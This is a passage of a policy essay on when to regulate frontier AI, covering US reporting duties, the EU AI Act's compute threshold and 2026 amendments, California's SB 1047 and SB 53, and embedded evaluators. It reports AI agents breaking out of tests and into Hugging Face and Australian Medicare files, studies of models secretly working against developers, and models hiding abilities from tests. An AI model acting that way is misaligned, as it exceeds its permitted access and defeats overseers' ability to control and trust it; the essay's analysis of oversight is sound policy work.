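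A partial solution is a conditional rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could decide now, for example, that a model can't be released if government testers find that it gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a rule would do more than a report alone to preserve the option of regulating later. But it would also be a substantive restriction, so companies would probably resist it more than they resisted the BIS draft.

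Even without such a rule, information has some use. A company can fix a flaw that testers find, and officials can warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of cyberattack.

Some people are suspicious of reporting duties because companies accept them readily. According to Winter and Bullock, no AI company that the draft would have covered objected to its basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by asking for more research, and a reporting system could cause the same delay if every report led only to a request for another. But companies may also accept a rule because complying is a small burden. Legislators could guard against delay by setting a date on which they must decide whether the reports justify stronger regulation.

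A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee candour either. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers' advice that companies should avoid writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A rule that requires companies to report only the tests they have already run gives them another reason not to test. A better rule would require tests for specified dangers, let government testers repeat some of them, and protect employees who say that a report is misleading.

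The duties may also grow. BIS expected more companies to reach its thresholds over time, and its fourth reporting subject had no obvious limit. Casper and colleagues reply that reporting will lead to stricter rules only if the evidence persuades policymakers. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because an agency can lengthen a questionnaire without persuading anyone. A limit on the hours required, or an expiry date like that of the Motor Car Act, would force someone to review the burden.

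A later government may also dismantle what an earlier one built. Biden created the reporting duty without Congress, so Trump could remove it the same way. A statute would have lasted longer but been harder to correct. That is a serious drawback for a licence, but for a report that takes each company a few weeks of work a year, losing the information seems to be the greater danger. The British institute has no statutory basis, yet it survived the change from Rishi Sunak's government to Keir Starmer's. Winter and Bullock note that both governments made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the institute's main performance measures.

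### The Australian Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that operates a computer by itself, accessed non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the failures that companies admitted after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

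If those dates are right, Australia learned of the intrusion after 84 days. OpenAI itself did not know for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting duty could not have shortened that period, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but a duty to keep records of what agents do and check them promptly might have.

The 2024 draft rule would probably have made little difference even after the incident. Companies' quarterly notices covered training runs and computing clusters, and the draft did not separately require them to report incidents. The fourth subject would have allowed BIS to ask about incidents, but if BIS had sent its questions soon after the July notice, OpenAI might have answered before it knew about this one. The next notice was not due until 15 October, five weeks after OpenAI told Australia. The answers would also have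 gone to the US government in confidence, with no duty to pass them to the Australian government.

A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have worked better. The table compares two possible limits from other laws. The EU's GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data, and California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents.

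| Time limit after discovery | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

With a 72-hour limit and a duty to tell the affected government directly, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner. With a 15-day limit, it might have heard 25 days sooner or no sooner. Earlier notice would have given officials more time to close the weakness and find out what the agent had seen.

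A reporting duty might have been more valuable across many incidents. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. But if there were dozens of incidents, a regulator who received prompt reports could have looked for a pattern without waiting for a lawsuit.

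### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, AI companies offered outsiders another way to learn what was happening. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and question staff. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

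METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already tried something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot that examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

OpenAI has started its programme, though on a smaller scale than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside groups.

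| Group | What it will examine | Agreed length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Not announced |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
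| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Not announced |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A regulator would probably want to know first whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that none of them checks this.

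Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can see. It also reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. So even generous access would not help much without enough people and time to use it.

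The terms give some protection against selective disclosure. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells them something and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal. Readers will at least have some idea of where evidence is missing.

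Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still deciding what evaluators could see and how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. It is unclear whether Faculty has begun. Anthropic told Reuters that established evaluators control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

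Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A whistleblower law could give them protection that an evaluator working by invitation cannot.

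## The EU AI Act: a law rewritten while it was being passed, and revised before it fully applied

The European Union's AI Act is a test of whether legislators can pass a comprehensive AI law early and then adapt it. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models in 2023. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on many high-risk uses of AI, six days before they were due to apply.

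*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma that is early enough to prevent harm but still flexible. One example is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a system while officials supervise and can stop the test if serious problems arise. NIH's containment rules similarly let biologists study a hazard while limiting the damage. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (Meckel, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) is more critical, arguing that the Act's fixed risk categories presume that people can define risks in advance. Both papers appeared before the high-risk duties applied, so they could judge only the Act's design.

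### From risky uses to powerful models

The 2021 draft sorted AI by what people would use it for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging who qualifies for a loan. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they had met the requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes would need only a disclosure notice, and most other uses would carry no new duties.

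This scheme depended on a system's intended purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows its product is high-risk, but a model that can write letters, poems and computer code has no single intended purpose, and the draft had no separate rules for such models.

National governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT, and their joint position of December 2022 would have extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT then made the gap a major political issue. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models.

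In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, with model developers following codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising young developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But they also had a principled argument, which Jeremy Howard had made that summer, that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. The main reply was that small companies building on a model would then bear the legal burden without being able to inspect or repair it.

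The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, with two tiers of duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news article in Arabic, summarises them:

- Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
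- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

Openly licensed models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The second tier goes further than the reporting duties in Biden's order, because companies must also reduce the risks they find. But it doesn't require a licence, so companies can release a model without the Commission's permission.

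### Calculating the threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. Anyone who knows the size of a model and its training data can estimate the figure:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models seem to use around 15 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to three models whose developers published the necessary figures.

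| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, medium version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion used for each token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The largest Llama model used almost four times the Act's training compute threshold, while the medium one is below it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

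The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's preamble, companies should know in advance whether they will exceed the limit, because training takes a lot of planning. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

### Why the number goes out of date

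DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, performed about as well as some leading American models on many tests. By the estimate above, its training took only a third of the computation that triggers the presumption, partly because the model uses a small share of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Ordinary models were also growing past the threshold. GPT-4 was one of very few above it in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. The 10²⁵ threshold can therefore miss an efficient model while covering too many others to single out the most advanced ones.

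A second difficulty comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer, and about 10¹⁶ if it first produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra computation can greatly improve the answer, but it doesn't count towards the threshold because it isn't training. Caputo thinks officials would have to stretch the meaning of "training" quite far to include it.

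Companies also train models further after the first stage, for example by rewarding correct solutions. The Act counts the cumulative total, so a company that further trains its own model has to add the later operations. The position is less clear when another company does the extra training. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. For the largest Llama, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company could add 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is more than the Act's threshold, and still be below the one-third limit.

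The best defence of the threshold is that it only has to be an easily applied first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation can identify models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't determine a developer's obligations by itself. The Act partly follows this approach. A company above the threshold can try to show that its model has no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

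The European Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to its official text of *Article 51*. A copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu still showed 10²⁵ after the amendments of July 2026. The defence is sound as long as officials look for models that the filter misses and update the number. Although a company has a strong reason to contest a classification that costs it money, it has no reason to volunteer a capable model that escaped classification.

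### The Act's means of correction

The Act has several means of correction besides a new law.

| Means | How it works | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | The Commission changes details such as the threshold | 10²⁵ still stood after July 2026 |
| Codes of practice | Experts turn general duties into specific measures that companies can choose to follow | The code for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025 |
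| Guidelines | The Commission explains how it interprets the Act | It issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025 |
| Review clauses | The Commission reconsiders the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year, and reports on the whole Act from 2029 | Legislators mentioned the yearly review when they added new bans in 2026 |
| Staged dates | Bans applied first, then duties on general-purpose models, then duties on high-risk uses | Legislators moved the high-risk dates in 2026 |

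Delegated acts should be quite fast. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives Parliament and the national governments three months to object to one, and either can extend that period by three months. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. That power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless one of them objects, which makes it easier to keep than the Motor Car Act, which had to be renewed every year.

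The guidelines show how interpretation can clarify a vague law. In January 2025 Caputo complained that nobody could tell whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would count as general-purpose models. Six months later the Commission suggested a rough minimum of 10²³ training operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is above the minimum. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth as many parameters and would fall far below it.

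Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The safety chapter gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, much less than California allows for certain AI incidents. Experts can update a code without reopening the law, but they finished this one more than two months late, only 23 days before the duties began.

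### The 2026 amendment

The largest correction required a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, which already have their own safety laws, has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

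The Omnibus attributes the delay to missing institutions. The technical standards that would have told companies how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that check compliance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

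The European Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply once standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Rules for dangerous models could be made conditional in the same way. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, companies would have to comply without them.

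The Omnibus also relaxed some duties permanently. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Small and medium-sized companies can also use a simpler quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before.

Other changes made the law stricter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when it supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own models. Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence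 pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Almost nobody had this use in mind in 2021, so the ban is an example of legislators responding to a harm after it became visible.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models kept to their original schedule. They began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to fix a problem, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would do little about an openly published model. Neither the British nor the American testing institute has such powers.

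The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports.

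The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No court has ruled on this. Even under the official's interpretation, the law would apply only after containment had failed. A licence for development, one of the options in the 2023 white paper, would have applied earlier.

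On 6 November the AI Office asked the two companies how many incidents had happened and which ones had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The delay in discovering the Australian Medicare intrusion supports this claim.

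By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In November Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step. Three months is too short to judge enforcement, but the Commission has at least been able to question companies without first negotiating access.

### Compliance costs and missing products

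In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. According to a supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, a company without a quality management system might also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Such fixed costs favour large companies, as they do under the General Data Protection Regulation. The setup alone would cost a start-up more than it earned from a single €170,000 sale, while a company that sold a hundred such systems would spend at most €3,300 on each.

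These figures are forecasts that nobody can check until the high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus describes the burden as "heavier than expected", but its preamble gives no figure. Simpler quality management for small and medium-sized companies is a sensible response to the CEPS estimate, even if the estimate is inexact.

The best-known cases of companies keeping products out of Europe, which critics also cite, have causes other than the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones in June 2024 and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. A month later Meta said it would withhold its next models that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about how privacy law applied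 to training on Europeans' data. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. They are fairly good evidence that European regulation as a whole can delay products, but little evidence of this law's effects.

### Too early, or open to correction?

*A Moving Target*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the best short case that the Act came too early. It describes how legislators' rules kept falling behind the technology. They first wrote rules for individual applications, but then general-purpose models became more important. They added duties that companies had to meet before release and a threshold based on training, but then developers turned to reasoning and frequent updates, and the Code of Practice had to adjust the rules again.

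Leicht doubts that anyone can reliably foresee the next change. Investment in chips gives little warning, because companies can use the same chips for many kinds of AI. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to measure, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability. He supports transparency rules, which are useful whatever the technology looks like, but thinks they are too small for the problem. He also rejects conditional rules for now. Companies would have to guess what a vague condition meant, and would be tempted to get around a precise test by training for it or making a model hide its abilities. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may never take effect.

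His account explains the history of the general-purpose rules well, but not the delay. Legislators postponed the duties on high-risk uses, the oldest part of the Act, and left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The law still described software that ranks job applicants, despite any changes since 2021. The standards and authorities were missing because the EU had set deadlines before building the institutions to meet them. This supports Winter and Bullock's argument that governments need years to build capacity, and is a reason to start that work earlier.

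The more favourable reading is that the law can be corrected. The Omnibus took effect about eight months after it was proposed. The first revision of the NIH guidelines took roughly twice as long, and the reform of American nuclear licensing took far longer. The Omnibus also tightened some rules while relaxing others, which would be unlikely if industry had simply captured the process.

NIH relaxed its rules in response to reassuring experiments, whereas the EU postponed the high-risk duties before anyone had seen them work. The EU therefore learned that it was unready, but not whether the rules were too strict. Political pressure also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused, but it proposed a delay four months later. Officials had not changed the compute threshold, even though they had better evidence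 that it was out of date and an easier way to revise it.

The postponement may also make some systems harder to control later. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them, and the company can keep selling the same version, unless its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private users have no such deadline. Developers update software often, so many systems may lose the exemption. Even so, companies now have sixteen more months to sell employers and banks systems that might never have to comply.

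## California's SB 1047: vetoed as premature, followed by a law on disclosure

California came close to adopting much of the 2023 programme for frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Comparing the two shows fairly directly how a year of waiting changed the state's rules.

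### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Developers of these models would have had several duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests.
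- Before release, they had to assess the model, add appropriate safeguards, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.
- They could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".
- From January 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- They had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

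Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The Attorney General could sue over lesser harm if a developer's breach of the rules injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and up to 30% for later breaches. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

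SB 1047 was a substantive restriction because it would have forbidden some releases, but it would not have required developers to obtain a licence. Each developer would have judged its own model, and the state could have challenged that judgement afterwards. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so once someone had published or stolen the weights, the bill relied on precautions the developer had already taken.

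The bill was also an adaptive rule. From 2027, a state agency would have had to update the compute threshold every year, with the approval of a new nine-member board. If the agency failed to act, the original threshold would have remained in force.

### Ball's case for waiting

*The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the bill was premature. Ball, who later worked for the Trump White House and OpenAI, wrote that progress might stall, as it had after earlier bursts of excitement about AI, and that the bill would not have applied to any model the public could then use. If dangerous models did appear, legislators could write a law that fitted the actual danger. Evidence of that danger would probably push the federal government to act, and Ball thought it better suited to the task than California. He also worried about setting a precedent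 for regulating new technologies on the basis of speculative risks.

Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball answered that this worry makes sense only to someone who believes three things:

1. Models will leap from doing little harm to causing catastrophes of the kind the bill described.
2. The dangerous models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

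He found the leap the most believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes just good enough to help an attacker could quickly cause great harm.

Ball thought a loss of control much less likely, though he accepted that any one of four routes would be enough to cause one. A company might openly publish the first dangerous model, but it would have to spend billions of dollars and then act fanatically. A company might control its private model poorly, but such companies can watch for suspicious use and cut people off. Developers such as Meta and Mistral might openly publish a model after a private one had proved dangerous, but they answered to investors, and Meta had tested Llama 3.1 quite thoroughly. A hostile government might build its own dangerous model, but a California court could do nothing about that.

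Ball rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. He pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took sweeping control of the economy within weeks, and to SB 1047, which California nearly enacted without any demonstrated danger. In an extreme case, he wrote, federal officials could use the Defense Production Act to seize everything the leading AI companies owned. This is doubtful, because Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953.

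### Do all three beliefs have to be true?

Ball is right that some loss of control is necessary, because a dangerous model can't do much damage to outsiders while its developer prevents both misuse and escape. The other two beliefs are not necessary. Models can improve steadily and still become dangerous before a legislature acts, especially if nobody is testing for the danger. A government can also be alarmed but slow to act, as Congress was over the Kids Online Safety Act.

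Both beliefs are really about time, and a simpler condition can replace them. Waiting is dangerous if

time from convincing evidence to an uncontrolled, dangerous model < time to pass a law and bring it into force

California provides one measurement of the right-hand side. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after the veto. That is near the upper end of Ball's range of 6 to 18 months, even though the governor and legislature both said they wanted a law. They would probably move faster in an emergency, as Ball's pandemic example suggests. But emergency measures tend to be crude, so someone who fears heavy regulation has a reason to prefer a law written calmly beforehand.

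Ball's confidence in private companies also seems misplaced now. He mainly considered whether they could catch customers who misused a model, but in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test with no malicious customer involved. The damage was far below the bill's definition of critical harm, so the attack doesn't confirm the whole chain of events, but it makes poor control look much more likely than he allowed.

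Ball gave no probabilities, but some invented ones show how his argument works. Suppose each of the four routes to losing control has a 10% chance and they are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If a leap has a 50% chance and a slow government response 20%, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.2, or about 3.4%. So Ball can think a leap quite plausible and still expect waiting to turn out well. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three are independent, which is unlikely. A sudden leap would give companies less time to improve their controls and governments less time to respond, so the true figure would be higher.

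Even a 3.4% chance of harm could justify a law if the harm were large enough. At that probability, a law certain to prevent a $500 million loss would be worth $17 million, and one certain to prevent a $100 billion loss would be worth $3.4 billion. To support his claim that the combination of beliefs needed to favour the bill would "defy reason", Ball would have to show not only that a disaster is unlikely but also that the bill's costs were too high for the risk it removed.

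Wiener replied that the bill would impose little burden. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" that turned companies' existing commitments into law. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from his office, notes that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to perform such safety evaluations and that its letter of opposition did not criticise a single provision.

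This reply is good for testing and shutdown but weaker for the ban on releases with an "unreasonable risk", because a company that misjudged that legal standard could be sued, not just embarrassed as it would be for breaking a voluntary promise. Anthropic had objected to this kind of uncertainty, complaining that an earlier version of the bill would have let the state sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened (Fortune, 2024).

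OpenAI also warned that companies would leave California and that differing state laws would create a confusing patchwork. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based. He largely agreed that a federal law would be better than separate state laws, but Congress had not passed one.

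### How much evidence does a rule need?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues criticised, Bommasani and his co-authors made a more general case for evidence. They wanted governments to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other existing tools. They also thought that policies involving greater commitment should require stronger evidence, and that a light policy, such as a duty to disclose test results, can help supply missing evidence.

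By this standard, SB 1047 contained two kinds of rules. The ban on risky releases was a fairly strong commitment, because a company might abandon a useful model and nobody would learn whether it would have been safe. The requirements for incident reports, published protocols and yearly audits were much lighter commitments, and they would have produced information. A legislature persuaded by Bommasani and his co-authors could have removed the ban and kept the rest.

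Newsom (2024) did not ask for that in his veto message. He gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
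- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". So he rejected the broader position that states should not regulate AI.

Newsom's reasons are somewhat inconsistent. Extending the law to smaller models would have meant regulating more companies on less evidence. Sorting systems by their use resembles the approach in the European Commission's 2021 draft, which did not deal well with general-purpose models. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, did not "buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill insufficiently comprehensive. Nobody can establish Newsom's real motive from this, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, supports the suspicion. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and limited most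 duties to companies with large revenues, so it did not address the small, specialised models that had worried him.

### The expert report and its historical examples

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, with Bommasani among its lead writers.

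Their historical examples included the early internet, where engineers' initial choices about security proved very hard to change, and the tobacco and oil industries, where companies' own researchers understood the harm long before the public did. The tobacco and oil examples support disclosure more than early restriction. If tobacco companies had been required to publish what they knew about cancer, governments could have acted sooner and on better evidence. The experts also denied that evidence has to consist of harm that has already happened, since scientists could predict what a nuclear weapon would do before anyone used one.

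That example only partly suits their purpose. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what the next AI model will do. The tobacco example seems closer, because AI companies also run tests whose results outsiders can't see.

The group recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It called its general approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that this approach lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's, and presents SB 53 as a way to ease it by producing evidence for later laws.

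### What companies must disclose under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models' weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and publicly justify any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of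 its assessments of risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

The law sets no safety standard for models. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

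Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
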